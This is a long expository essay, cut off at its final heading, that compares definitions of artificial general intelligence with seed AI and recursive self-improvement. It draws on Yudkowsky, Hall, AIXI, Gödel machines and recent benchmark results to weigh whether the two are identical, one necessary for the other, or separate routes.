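# General intelligence and seed AI: the same thing, one dependent on the other, or separate routes

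## What the two terms mean and how they could be related

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the ability of a machine to learn and perform most cognitive tasks at about human level. A seed AI is an artificial intelligence designed to understand and rewrite itself, so that each improvement helps it make the next. It may start well below human level. Forecasters disagree about how the two are related. Some treat them as the same thing. Some think a machine can become generally intelligent only by improving itself, while others think it can't improve itself much until it is already fairly general. Still others expect that engineers could build either one without the other. If they are right, a company that never builds a self-improving system might still build a general one, which would be impossible if general intelligence required self-improvement.

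### General intelligence

Mark Gubrud proposed an early definition of AGI in a 1997 paper on international security. According to METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, the term covered systems that rival the human brain in complexity and speed, reason with general knowledge, and can do the work of a human intelligence in essentially any phase of industry or war. Later writers have mostly kept humans as the standard but disagreed about what to compare. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, sorts current definitions by what counts as an achievement: human-level mental abilities, the human labour a system can replace, or how efficiently it learns.

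*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed recent proposal for defining human-level ability. It sets the standard at the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Hendrycks and colleagues derive ten abilities, including working memory, reading and writing, and visual processing, from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a standard psychological theory of human mental abilities that rests on a century of test results. Each ability is worth 10%, and a score of 100% means AGI. OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) scored 27%, and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%. Both got zero for long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning from experience. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that a system could score 90% overall with a zero for this ability and be, in effect, an amnesiac. In *Do we already have AGI?* (2026), Todd guesses that even 100% wouldn't be enough,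 since some of the missing abilities will be hard to build a test for.

The economic definition comes from OpenAI's 2018 Charter, which describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Business Standard, in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* (2026), splits this into two requirements, breadth and autonomy, so a system that could do most jobs but only with a person directing every step would fail. In Information Age's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here experts disagree* (2026), Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney questioned who decides which work is valuable and called this part of the definition a value judgement.

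*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Its benchmark puts a system into an unfamiliar game with no instructions or stated goal, then compares the number of moves it takes with the number human players take. A system that uses blind trial and error scores badly even if it eventually wins.

One machine can look quite different against these bars. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, said that observers in the future might see it as the model that marked the arrival of AGI. Astra scored 62.7% on the standard version of ARC-AGI-3, and 99.9% with a set-up that let it keep its own reasoning from one move to the next. In March the best systems had scored below 1%. On a test of whether a model can automate a multi-step workflow, however, Business Standard gives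 its score as 41.4%. Someone who cares about efficient learning has reason to be impressed, and someone who cares about replacing labour has reason to wait. (No single benchmark is the same thing as the definition behind it. ARC Prize itself declined to treat the result as proof of AGI, because its game worlds are closed and rule-bound.)

In *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (2026), Musser also explains that generality and level of intelligence are separate dimensions, a distinction that matters a good deal for self-improvement. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, and the first large language models were general though barely articulate. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google told Musser that AGI arrived when machines began to have language. By that usage, a system can have general intelligence but very little of it. Most people who forecast AGI mean something more demanding, but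 anyone who claims that a machine needs "some" general intelligence before it can do something is using the weaker meaning.

None of these definitions mentions self-improvement. Programming and AI research are skills people are paid for, so a system that met the broadest definitions ought to have them. A familiar argument starts there and concludes that any human-level AI could improve its own code, but the definitions don't settle whether that is true. Hendrycks and colleagues, for example, deliberately leave out specialised professional know-how, and most well-educated adults could not build a better language model.

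### Seed AI

The term "seed AI" is about as old, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who by 2002 was a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, says that he invented it. On 7 September 1998 he announced a long, half-finished web document, "Coding a Transhuman AI". *SITE: Coding A Transhuman AI* (1998), the announcement, lists a section headed "Seed AIs" and gives "The Art of Seed AIs" as one of several alternative titles. Yudkowsky credited Max More with prompting the work by challenging the assertion that human-level AI implies AI beyond the human level, so what general intelligence leads to was in dispute from the start.

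Fourteen months later, somebody on the Extropians mailing list, a forum for people interested in radical future technology, gave his own account of seed AI. Yudkowsky (1999) replied in *Re: AI* that he had invented the term, and explained that a seed AI understands its own source code and can rewrite both the code and its own architecture. It redesigns itself to become more intelligent, uses the new intelligence to redesign itself again, and continues until it reaches the limits of the available hardware or becomes clever enough to create nanotechnology.

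Most later discussion relies on a slightly different definition. Yudkowsky (2002), in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, calls a seed AI "an AI designed for self-understanding, self-modification, and recursive self-improvement". Because this definition requires only that the AI be designed for these things, it can include a program that doesn't yet understand its own code, which the 1999 wording excludes. A program can therefore be a seed AI from its first day, while it understands almost nothing and human programmers do nearly all the work. Yudkowsky wrote in the same paper that seed AI is no workaround for the challenge of general intelligence, because the design helps only once the system has some intelligence to use.

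Yudkowsky's *Re: AI:This is how we do it*, a mailing-list message of February 2002, gives the formula "Seed AI = General AI + self-improving AI + Friendly AI", where "Friendly" means safe and benevolent. He guessed that 80% of the effort would go into general intelligence and 10% into each of the other two, though he had not built a seed AI. In this usage, general intelligence is a large component of seed AI, so the two terms can't be synonyms. An earlier notice, Yudkowsky's *Coding a Transhuman AI 2.0a Published*, makes a similar distinction. It describes how to build a general intelligence "along with" the particular problems of making one that modifies itself. Other people have used the terms more loosely. The *Seed AI* entry on LessWrong, a discussion site, describes a seed AI as an AGI that rewrites its own source code, but also says that it starts with minimal intelligence.

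### Four kinds of improvement

"Self-improving" is an even slipperier word than "general", because people apply it to at least four different processes.

A system can get better at a task without changing its learning algorithm, as a neural network does when it trains on more data and a person does when they study mathematics. Humans are largely unable to change theirs. We can think thoughts about thoughts, as Yudkowsky puts it, but we can't think thoughts about individual neurons, let alone edit them.

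A program can also rewrite its own code without becoming any cleverer. An optimizing compiler, which turns a programmer's code into fast machine code, can compile its own source to produce a faster compiler. When the faster compiler compiles the same source, it produces exactly the same result as before, only sooner, so the process ends after one round. Yudkowsky makes the related point that compilers speed programs up but don't improve their design.

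Designing a successor is different again, since the designer may leave its own code alone and build something else. Hendrycks and colleagues use the term "Recursive AI" for a system that can carry out the entire cycle of AI research and development and create markedly more advanced systems without human input. They list it separately from AGI and note that some of the types on their list can arrive before or after AGI. The line between rewriting oneself and building a successor is thin. After enough rounds of rewriting, a program may not share a single line with the original, and whether it is still the same program is debatable. This hardly matters for a forecast, because a better system exists either way, and the forecaster needs to know whether it is also better at producing the next one.

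That last ability, getting better at improving, makes the process recursive, and none of the other processes guarantees it. J. S. Hall supposes that humans can, given enough time, create an artificial mind equal to their own. That mind could then create another of the same level, but it doesn't follow that either is capable of unlimited self-improvement. Hall's assumption is consistent with a long line of successors, each exactly as able as its parent.

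### Weak and strong self-improvement

The underlying distinction comes from Yudkowsky's 2002 paper, which divides a self-improving process into an improver and a content base. When the improver stays constant and feedback occurs only within the content, Yudkowsky calls the process weakly self-improving. One example is human culture, where the brain is the improver and culture is the content base. People have accumulated knowledge at an accelerating rate for tens of thousands of years, because having some knowledge makes it easier to get more. Writing helps people do mathematics, for instance, which helps them do physics. The brain has stayed essentially the same over that period. The other example is hominid evolution, in which mutation and selection kept working the same way while the genes they acted on became more capable.

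A seed AI is meant to be a strongly self-improving process, in which improvements to the content make the improver more intelligent. Once the AI has improved one of its own components, both it and its programmers are partly the cause of that component. If the AI then becomes more intelligent, through its own work or the programmers', it may be able to improve the component again. Yudkowsky cautions that a second round of improvement doesn't ensure a third, and that if the AI has improved only a few small parts of itself, the resulting further gains will probably be small compared with what the programmers are contributing.

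A little notation helps here, though it isn't his. Let K be the stock of knowledge and c the ability of whatever is adding to it. The weak case is then roughly

dK/dt = cK, with c constant,

and K grows exponentially. In the strong case c depends on K. For a seed AI, c starts near zero, so early progress may be far slower than the progress of human culture. If c later rises steeply the growth can outrun any exponential, and if further improvements become hard to find c may barely rise at all. Yudkowsky draws the same moral in words: the exponential record of human culture sets neither a minimum speed for a seed AI's early development nor a maximum speed for its later development.

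Two common inferences are therefore invalid. Exponential growth is not evidence that the improver is getting smarter, since human culture grew exponentially while human brains stayed the same. Evidence that a system is strongly self-improving also does not show that it will improve quickly.

An AI company lies somewhere between the two cases. If its models play no part in research, people of roughly constant ability are working on a growing stock of software, and the process is weak. As the models take over more of the research, they become part of the system that improves them, and the process gradually becomes stronger, even if no single program rewrites itself.

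### The possible relations

There are four positions on how general intelligence and seed AI are related. The identity claim is that they are the same thing, by definition or in every real case. The necessity claim is that general intelligence can be reached only through recursive self-improvement. The prerequisite claim is that self-improvement achieves little until a system has some general intelligence. The separate-routes claim is that general intelligence and seed AI can each be reached without the other.

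The easiest way to see what these views imply is to sort systems by whether they are general and whether they improve themselves in the strong sense.

| | Not strongly self-improving | Strongly self-improving |
|---|---|---|
| **General** | A human being | No agreed example (a seed AI that succeeded would be here) |
| **Not general** | A pocket calculator | EURISKO, arguably |

EURISKO is the most doubtful entry. Douglas Lenat's program used heuristics, or rules of thumb, that could modify themselves, so part of the improver could change. Nobody would call the program generally intelligent. Yudkowsky acknowledges that its results were controversial, and whether it belongs in the cell depends on how much improvement one requires, and for how long.

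If general intelligence and seed AI are the same thing, there can be no general intelligence without self-improvement, as in human beings, and no self-improvement without general intelligence, as in EURISKO. Human beings are enough to refute the claim if it covers every kind of intelligence. If its defenders limit it to machines, they still have to account for language models, which by Agüera y Arcas's low bar have been general for years, whether or not they have improved themselves.

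The necessity claim requires only that the human being's cell contain no machines. But the claim is about how a system became general, and the grid records only what the system is like now. Suppose a seed AI improved itself to human level and its owners then froze it. The frozen system would be general and no longer improving itself, so it would belong in that cell, but it would not contradict the necessity claim. A real counterexample must have reached general intelligence without recursive self-improvement at any stage.

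The prerequisite claim requires EURISKO's cell to be empty, or at least to contain nothing that improves itself substantially. Whether a system belongs in that cell depends on how high the bar for generality is set. Yudkowsky expected a successful project to start with a primitive general intelligence, which would have all the right parts in crude form, and build up from there. Compared with a well-educated adult, such a system isn't general, so it would fall in EURISKO's cell and appear to refute the prerequisite claim. By the low bar, it is general and supports the claim. People who agree on every fact about such a system can therefore still disagree about what it proves, because they define generality differently.

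The separate-routes position is the only one that doesn't rule out any combination of general intelligence and seed AI. It requires that each could exist without the other, but not that a system of either kind exists today.

If the necessity claim and the prerequisite claim are both true, both disputed cells are empty, just as the identity claim says. But then a machine can't become general until it improves itself, and can't improve itself until it is general. To avoid this circle, the general intelligence required at the start must be much less than the general intelligence that results, and human designers must supply the starting amount. The bootstrap problem is whether they can supply enough, since a weak system may be too weak to improve itself much.

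### What "needs" can mean

A cell may be empty for several reasons, and writers who use the verb "needs" often don't make clear which one they mean. "General intelligence needs self-improvement" can be a claim about definitions, like saying that a triangle needs three sides. It can also mean that physical law allows no other way to build general intelligence, that human builders with their actual abilities won't manage it otherwise, or only that self-improvement is the fastest way.

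A conceivable counterexample is enough to refute a claim about definitions, but refuting a claim about physical law takes a counterexample that could actually exist. Human intelligence is one. Evolution produced it from about 750 megabytes of DNA, by Yudkowsky's count, and on his account evolution was a weakly self-improving process throughout. So general intelligence doesn't physically require strong self-improvement.

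Yudkowsky allows that there may be a barrier that lets DNA specify a thinking system but prevents any amount of human design from doing so. He doesn't argue that the barrier exists, but the fact that evolution produced general intelligence can't rule it out, because evolution had vastly more time than any programming team. Only a general system that people had built without recursive self-improvement would show that it doesn't exist. Such a barrier wouldn't automatically help the case for seed AI, since people would have to design the seed.

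The claim about speed is the hardest to refute, because even a success by another route leaves it standing if that route was slower. It is also the least that anyone could mean by "needs", and it is easy to argue for this version and then draw conclusions that require a stronger one. Compare two sentences:

- General intelligence needs a seed AI, in the sense that a seed AI would get there sooner than programmers working without one.
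- General intelligence needs a seed AI, in the sense that nothing counts as generally intelligent unless it began as one.

The first claim may well be true. The second is false, because human beings are generally intelligent and did not begin as seed AIs. A forecaster who has established only the first claim can't conclude that a company which avoids self-improvement will fail to reach general intelligence, because the company might just take longer.

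## Are general intelligence and seed AI the same thing?

Human beings have general intelligence but are not seed AIs, so the two are not the same thing in every case. They could still be the same in machines. The two terms might have the same meaning when applied to machines, or they might differ in meaning but describe the same systems, because any machine with general intelligence would be able to improve itself.

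### Reference definitions

The LessWrong entry on seed AI, the nearest thing to a dictionary definition, describes an AGI that rewrites its own source code without human help, starting with minimal intelligence and reaching human-equivalent reasoning only after many iterations. This is a contradiction if AGI means a machine at about human level, as it does for most forecasters, because the program would be an AGI before it reached that level.

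The contradiction disappears under the low bar for generality, because the primitive general intelligence Yudkowsky expected to start from would clear it. He called such a system a "complete but imbecilic mind" and distinguished general from generic. A neural network is generic because programmers can train it on a wide range of problems, but in his view such a tool isn't a complete mind. An imbecilic mind could therefore be an AGI with minimal intelligence. But people who ask what year AGI will arrive don't mean a system like that, so equating it with seed AI doesn't help forecast the year.

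Even with the low bar, the definition doesn't make the terms synonyms. If a seed AI is an AGI that rewrites its own code, there can also be AGIs that don't, just as there are rectangles that aren't squares.

Earlier versions of the entry avoided the problem. One defined a seed AI as a program with sub-human intelligence that would serve as the starting point for a self-improving AGI, so the seed and the AGI were different things. The revision history on LessWrong shows that somebody then replaced "a program" with "an AGI", which made an AGI the starting point for an AGI. A later rewrite removed the starting point and introduced the present definition. Together, these edits took a description of what a seed AI grows into and made it a description of the seed AI itself. The entry has also aged, and a contributor explains in the edit log that they tagged it for an update because it still described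 the Singularity Institute as trying to build a seed AI.

In October 2026, an encyclopedia defined the broader term, recursive self-improvement, as an AI system repeatedly designing a more capable successor. The definition doesn't mention generality, and a system could meet it without being general or changing its own code. Reference definitions therefore differ on whether general intelligence is part of the concept, so looking up the terms can't settle whether general intelligence and seed AI are the same thing.

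### "RSI is the new AGI"

In 2026 AI companies began publicly announcing recursive self-improvement (RSI) as a goal. *RSI Is the New AGI*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, traces the surge of interest to a report in which Anthropic said its model Claude had written or co-written 80% of the company's code as of May 2026. OpenAI announced that it saw early signs of RSI in its own systems, and the Japanese research organisation Sakana AI started an RSI Lab. The analyst Michael Spencer observed that the latest very large seed funding rounds had gone to start-ups working on RSI.

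The headline means that fashion has shifted from one goal to another, which could hardly happen if the two goals were the same. The article itself treats RSI and AGI as separate, distant prospects. Researchers have also proposed a separate test for RSI, the Meta-Agent Challenge.

Anthropic also separates the two in its scenarios. In the one it considers most likely, AI keeps speeding up software engineering while people stay in control of model research and development. AI becomes capable of improving itself only in a different, more extreme scenario. A company can therefore expect its models to become very good at a wide range of programming work without expecting them to take over improving themselves. That expectation may not hold, since a system that can do all the programming might be hard to keep out of the rest of model research and development.

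### The argument from programming skill

This worry is the basis for the better version of the identity claim, in which the terms differ in meaning but apply to the same machines. Yudkowsky argued in 2002 that if humans can program an AI to human level, a human-level AI could master the same programming problem. To get from there to the identity claim takes several steps:

1. Human programmers can build an AI that reaches human level.
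2. A human-level AI can do the intellectual work that humans can do, including programming.
3. So it can do the programming that produced a human-level AI.
4. If it can do that programming, it can also produce something better.
5. It can apply the improvement to itself, or to a successor that does the same again.

The necessity claim's supporters will object that people can't build a human-level AI without recursive self-improvement, which doesn't separate general intelligence from seed AI. If they're right, any general machine must have improved itself during its development, and presumably it still can unless its owners have stopped it.

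A more promising objection used to be that an early human-level AI might be bad at programming. In *Self-improving AI*, Hall (2007) expected the first ones to be secretaries and truck drivers, because automatic programming was then one of the least developed parts of the field. He was wrong about the order, since machines became good at programming before they could do everything a secretary does. According to *RSI Is the New AGI*, Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, solved less than 20% of open-ended coding problems in September 2025 and 76% by May 2026. Anthropic used a language model to sort the problems by difficulty, so the exact figures are somewhat uncertain.

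But writing code is only part of producing a better AI. Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of Mechanize, pointed to "data and compute bottlenecks" as obstacles to recursive self-improvement. Even a programmer who writes flawless code needs training data and enough computers to test an idea. A human-level AI would need them too, and its intelligence wouldn't supply them.

The argument also relies on the ambiguity of "humans" in "humans can program an AI to human level". No single human can do this. If people manage it, it will take thousands of researchers drawing on decades of published work. An AI that matched one capable person would match only one member of the group that built it, but the argument works only if the AI matches the whole group.

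The usual reply is that software is easy to copy and speed up, but Hall distinguished speed from the ability to learn without limit. He calculated that if computers kept improving at the rate of Moore's law, the first human-level AI program would run a thousand times as fast as a person ten years later. It could then take a college course in ten minutes and produce a human lifetime's intellectual output in a couple of weeks. But he suspected that a single mind, even with unlimited time, might become so set in its ways that it got stuck. Science often depends on a maverick who rejects what everybody else in the field believes, as Alfred Wegener did with continental drift. A thousand copies of one mind would supply as much labour as a research community but would lack its disagreements, unless somebody made the copies think differently.

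### Building an equal and improving without limit

Even if the AI can match the whole field, it may only be able to produce successors as able as itself, and a line of such successors would never improve. Hall therefore asked whether there is a level of ability at which a program can improve itself without limit, and called this level "universality".

The name comes from computing. A computer with a fairly small set of basic operations can, given enough time and memory, compute anything that any other computer can. Adding operations makes it faster, or easier to program, but doesn't extend what it can compute. If learning works the same way, a mind that crosses some threshold can eventually learn anything that any other mind can, while a mind below the threshold will never learn some things, however long it works.

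The obvious evidence against universality is that every known learner seems to have a ceiling. Chimpanzees learn a great deal, but Hall says they will never create even a chimp-level AI. Humans learn fast as children and then slow down, without runaway self-improvement. Programs designed to improve themselves also stopped making progress.

Hall draws a more theoretical objection from the study of inductive bias, a learner's tendency to favour some hypotheses over others before it has seen the data. A learner without this bias can't choose between the endless patterns that fit the data. A strong bias helps it learn quickly where the bias suits the world, but makes it learn poorly elsewhere. So any learner fast enough to be useful must be limited in what it can learn.

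On the other side, Hall draws on Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction. Solomonoff's method finds any regularity in a string of symbols. No computer can carry it out exactly, but there seems to be no barrier to better and better approximations, so Hall concludes that nobody can prove that learning must stop at some fixed level. This argument is weaker than it looks, because better approximations may exist that a given learner has no way of finding, just as aircraft were possible before anyone knew how to build them.

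He finds stronger support in evolution, which also searches and builds on what it finds. As organisms become more complicated, the number of possible changes grows enormously, and such a search should have stalled at single-celled life. It didn't, so some feature of how genes represent organisms must keep the search manageable. Programmers might be able to copy that feature once they understand it.

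Hall also compares humans with our closest relatives. Humans and chimpanzees have almost the same genes, yet humans have spread over the planet by inventing things. Neanderthals had brains about 10% larger than ours, but according to the account Hall relies on, their technology barely changed for 100,000 years. He thinks only a difference in kind could explain a gap this large, and suggests an unlimited ability to learn. That would explain it, but so would language or larger social groups. Hall concedes that nobody knows whether Neanderthals had language.

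Hall relies most on the example of the scientific community. Individuals forget, age and die, but the community has no apparent limit on what it can learn, and it has repeatedly replaced ideas that seemed natural to everybody. Individual scientists often have the wrong inductive bias for a problem, but together they can try many biases until one fits. Hall reasons that if people can build a human-level machine, they can build a collection of machines that works as a scientific community does, so unlimited learning is possible. He suggests that the average person may fall just below universality, and that machines will need to reach the level of research scientists and form a community before unlimited feedback can begin.

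If he is right, a single AI at the level of an ordinary adult would be general without being capable of unlimited improvement. The scientific community is also an awkward example of self-improvement because, like the rest of human culture, it is only weakly self-improving. Scientists have better theories and instruments than they had in 1700, but much the same brains. Hall gives a good reason to think that general minds can go on learning indefinitely, but so far they have learned without redesigning themselves, which is what a seed AI is supposed to do.

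### Access to one's own design

According to a passage that editors later cut from the LessWrong entry, humans haven't redesigned their brains because they lack access to the machinery, though they are intelligent enough to think about the problem. When contributors wrote the passage, people had no drugs that made them learn faster and no chips that raised their intelligence. Brains also evolved before there was any deliberate thought, and the design couldn't be tidied up afterward by evolution.

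A defender of the identity claim can use this passage to argue that an AI runs on a computer, which gives it the access that humans did not evolve to have, so humans are no guide to what a general machine would do. But the same passage allows that self-improvement might be much harder for neural networks than for other designs, and today's general-purpose AI systems are neural networks. Their abilities lie mostly in billions of numerical weights that nobody wrote by hand and nobody can read like a program. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) finds no established evidence that deployed language models can inspect and control their own weights, and adds that the full set of weights is orders of magnitude larger than the amount of text a model can take in at once.

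A model can train a successor without reading its own weights, but it needs computers, data and permission, which its owners can provide or withhold. If one copy of a model was given these and improved its successors while another copy answered customers' questions, both would have the same general intelligence, but only the first would be taking part in recursive self-improvement. At most, the argument from programming skill shows that a sufficiently able general machine could become part of a self-improving process if people let it.

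### AIXI: general intelligence that never changes its own rule

All of this relies on fairly loose ideas of learning and improvement. Mathematical models make them exact, and the best-known model of a perfectly general agent contains no self-improvement. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, describes AIXI, an agent that acts, receives an observation and a reward, and then acts again until the end of its life. It chooses each action by one rule:

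aₖ = arg max(aₖ) Σ(oₖrₖ) … max(aₘ) Σ(oₘrₘ) [rₖ + … + rₘ] × Σ(q) 2^−ℓ(q)

The brackets after "max" and "Σ" show what each one ranges over. The last sum covers only those programs q for which U(q, a₁…aₘ) = o₁r₁…oₘrₘ. The symbols mean:

- k is the current cycle and m is the last one, so m sets the agent's lifetime.
- aₖ is the action the agent takes in cycle k. The observation oₖ and the reward rₖ come back from the environment.
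- q is a computer program that might be producing those observations and rewards, so each q is a hypothesis about how the world works.
- U is a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. U(q, a₁…aₘ) is its output when it runs q on the agent's actions.
- ℓ(q) is the length of q in bits, and 2^−ℓ(q) is the weight the hypothesis gets. Each extra bit halves the weight, so simple hypotheses count for more.
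- "Max" picks the action with the highest value, "Σ" adds up over every possible observation and reward, and "arg max" returns the best action itself, not its value.

The maximums and sums alternate because the agent will see the result of each action before choosing the next, much as a chess player considers a move, then the replies, then the next move.

For example, suppose two programs fit everything that has happened so far, one 10 bits long and the other 13. The shorter program has eight times the weight. Under the shorter program, pulling a lever gives a reward of 1 and pressing a button gives nothing. Under the longer one, the lever gives nothing and the button gives 5. If the agent looks only one cycle ahead, the lever scores 8 × 1 = 8 and the button scores 1 × 5 = 5, so it pulls the lever. If the lever then gives nothing, the shorter program no longer fits the record and drops out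 of the sum, so the agent presses the button next.

AIXI is general by construction because it sums over every environment a computer program could produce. Nobody has to tell it whether it is playing chess or controlling a robot. Shane Legg and Hutter used this idea to define a measure of intelligence, which adds up the reward an agent would be expected to earn in each computable environment, giving more weight to simpler ones. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains that AIXI is the upper bound on this measure by definition.

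It learns, since its predictions improve as its record grows, but the rule that turns the record into an action stays the same in every cycle. In Yudkowsky's terms, the improver is constant. Self-improvement also couldn't raise its score on the measure, because no agent can score higher.

Hutter writes that a robot with an AIXI brain would "likely" improve itself, because that would help it collect reward. He offers this as one of many largely unexplored questions, and self-improvement is hard to express in AIXI's formula. The agent's actions can affect the program q, which produces its observations and rewards, but not the calculation that selects those actions, because the model places that calculation outside the environment. The robot might fit itself with better arms, but the formula has no term for a better decision rule.

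Nobody can build AIXI, since no computer can evaluate the rule. It is only "limit-computable", which means a computer could produce a series of guesses that eventually settled on the right action, but there would be no way to determine when they had settled. Hutter's scaled-down version, AIXItl, works within fixed limits on time and space but is still far too slow to use. A rougher approximation, MC-AIXI-CTW, did run, and it learned noughts and crosses, Pacman and a simple form of poker by trial and error, without being given the rules. It learns these different tasks with one fixed method, though it is very far from human level.

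Later work has also seriously weakened the claim that AIXI is the most intelligent possible agent. A program's length depends on the language it is written in, so the weights depend on the choice of the universal machine U. Hutter's 2012 account allows any reasonable choice. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Jan Leike and Hutter, 2015) constructs choices that make AIXI misbehave drastically. AIXI doesn't explore enough to correct a bad starting bias, so the bias can last indefinitely. AIXI built with one universal machine can also score near the bottom of the scale when scored with another, while any computable strategy can score near the top under a suitable choice.

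This weakens the ranking more than the counterexample. AIXI still considers every computable environment and still never changes its rule, so general intelligence and self-improvement are separate ideas, even in the most complete mathematical definition of general intelligence available. But AIXI doesn't show that a machine with finite computing power can reach general intelligence without improving itself. AIXI does without self-improvement partly because the model gives it unlimited computation. A real machine has limited computing power, and finding a better way to use it is the kind of improvement a seed AI would look for.

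### The Gödel machine: both in one design

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a computer whose program can rewrite any part of itself once it has found a proof that the rewrite is useful. The LessWrong entry cites this design as a rigorous specification for a self-improving AGI.

The machine's initial software has two parts. A problem solver deals with the outside world, and it can be any ordinary learning program, even a bad one. A proof searcher runs alongside it. Schmidhuber supplies the searcher with axioms that describe the hardware, the initial software, the costs and rewards, and whatever is known about the environment. He also supplies a utility function, typically

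u(s, Env) = Eμ[r(now) + … + r(T) | s, Env].

Here s is the complete state of the machine, including its software, Env is the state of the environment, r is the reward at a given time, and T is the end of the machine's life. Eμ is an average over the ways the environment might respond, weighted by the probability distribution μ. The utility of a state is therefore the total reward the machine can expect from now on.

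The searcher works through pairs, each consisting of a possible rewrite and an attempted proof. It looks for a proof of this statement:

u(state if the rewrite runs now) > u(state if the search continues).

When it finds such a proof, the machine runs the rewrite, which may replace the problem solver, the proof searcher or both. Schmidhuber proves that such a change is globally optimal, provided that the axioms are consistent. His proof depends on the right-hand side of the inequality, the value of continuing the search, which includes the chance of finding any better rewrite later. A rewrite that exceeds this value is therefore better than waiting, as well as better than the current program. The result is relative to the axioms, the utility function and the initial searcher, so it doesn't mean that the new program is the best possible one.

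The rule also explains how self-improvement can be recursive without an endless hierarchy of improvers. If a separate program improved the searcher, that program would need another to improve it, and so on. In the Gödel machine, which is capable of strong self-improvement in the full sense, the searcher is part of the software it searches over, so a proof that a rewrite is useful already accounts for its effect on all later rewrites.

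The design's generality comes from its other parts. The utility function and the environment can be almost anything that formal axioms can express, and Schmidhuber suggests AIXItl as one possible initial problem solver. That version combines a general agent and a self-improver in one machine. He also describes how the machine might improve on AIXItl, which has a very long set-up phase. If pressing a lever earns the maximum reward in some environment, and the axioms make this easy to prove, the machine can interrupt the set-up and start pressing the lever.

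But a machine of this design can still have one property without the other. If it starts with AIXItl and never finds a useful proof, it remains a general problem solver but never improves itself. If its only task is to find the shortest route through a network before a deadline, one of Schmidhuber's examples, it can still rewrite its software to do this better, and it may end up with a program that is good for little else. Schmidhuber also points out that in some dull environments the machine would get the most utility by becoming dumb, and would delete most of its software, including the proof searcher. It would then have improved itself by its own utility function while losing general intelligence by any of the definitions of AGI.

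Nobody has built a full Gödel machine either. Under Gödel's incompleteness theorem, any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, so the machine must skip good rewrites whose value it can't prove. Schmidhuber isn't troubled by this, since he thinks humans can't do much without a proof either. That seems wrong about engineering, where programmers constantly adopt changes because they did well in tests. Zhang and colleagues say practical self-modifying systems have likewise replaced proof with measured performance.

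The more immediate problem is how long the search could take. Schmidhuber's searcher tries short proof-generating programs before long ones, and he proves that it is slower than the best such program by at most a constant factor. The factor is 1/P, where P is the share of search time that the best program gets. If there are ten possible instructions and the right program is fifty instructions long, then P is 10^−50 under his simplest scheme, and the guarantee allows a slowdown of 10^50. The search is mathematically optimal because this factor doesn't grow with the difficulty of the problem, but no computer could run a search that slow. Small changes may be easier to justify. In Schmidhuber's example, the machine could prove that doubling the speed of one subroutine was worthwhile without calculating how much total reward it would bring.

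### An introspection threshold

If a general agent can lack the ability to improve itself, perhaps some other ability marks the point at which self-improvement becomes possible. In a July 2026 preprint, Zhang and colleagues propose introspection, by which they mean a system's ability to simulate its own operation and make targeted changes to it, not consciousness. They take the idea from John von Neumann, who argued in the 1940s that simple machines can build only machines simpler than themselves, while machines above a certain complexity can build others as complex or more so.

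Zhang and colleagues start from Kleene's second recursion theorem. For any procedure f that always finishes and turns one program into another, the theorem guarantees a program e that behaves exactly like f(e), the program f produces from e's own code. If f turns a program into one that prints the original program's code, then e is a quine, a program that prints itself. Zhang and colleagues instead choose an f that simulates a program for a limited number of steps, evaluates the result and changes the code. The theorem then guarantees a program that simulates, evaluates and changes itself.

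They prove that a program of this kind can reach any source code through a finite series of self-modifications. The proof uses an evaluator that accepts every change, and the program works through all possible strings until it comes to the right one, so this is exhaustive search rather than unlimited self-improvement. A companion result shows that no procedure can decide, for every possible change, whether it is an improvement. They also show that if the evaluator checks proofs and the modifier searches for them, the program is equivalent to a Gödel machine, and the Gödel machine's optimality theorem applies to it.

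Zhang and colleagues, however, prove the result most relevant to a threshold. They show that a finite system that can deliberately write anything into any part of itself must contain a description of itself and a mechanism for reading it. The proof assumes that the system gets no outside supply of its own code and works out its changes itself. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a model no longer needs the internal description if an operator gives it its own weights. An AI company already stores its models' code and weights and can give the models access to them whenever it wants. The theorem also concerns the ability to change everything, and a system might improve itself for a long time while leaving some of its parts alone.

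So the introspection threshold remains, as they call it, a conjecture that a system can sustain recursive self-modification only if it begins with this introspective structure. Even if the conjecture is true, it doesn't show that general intelligence and seed AI are the same thing, because the structure has little to do with general intelligence. A program could contain a perfect description of itself and rewrite itself, yet still be unable to hold a conversation or add up a bill.

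Language models have roughly the opposite profile. They can do many things, but Zhang and colleagues conclude from their review of experiments that the models have only "quasi-introspection". The evidence on whether a model has special access to its own workings is mixed. Binder and colleagues found that a model predicted its own behaviour better than a second model trained on examples of that behaviour. Song and colleagues tested 21 models and concluded that apparent self-knowledge came from similarity between models, not privileged access. Some models can predict fairly well which questions they will get right, but they often fail to correct an error even when shown where it is.

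## Must general intelligence be reached through self-improvement?

Someone can accept that general intelligence and seed AI are different things and still think that people will get a general machine only by building a seed. The usual argument for this necessity claim is about the amount of work involved:

1. A generally intelligent machine contains more design than people can write by hand.
2. Only a system that improves itself can supply the rest.
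3. So people can reach general intelligence only through self-improvement.

This version is about what human builders can manage, not what physics allows, so the existence of human beings doesn't refute it. The argument works only if "design" means the same thing in both premises. Many people have argued that minds are too complicated to write by hand, but it is much harder to find anyone who argues that self-improvement is the only way around this.

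### Turing's sixty programmers

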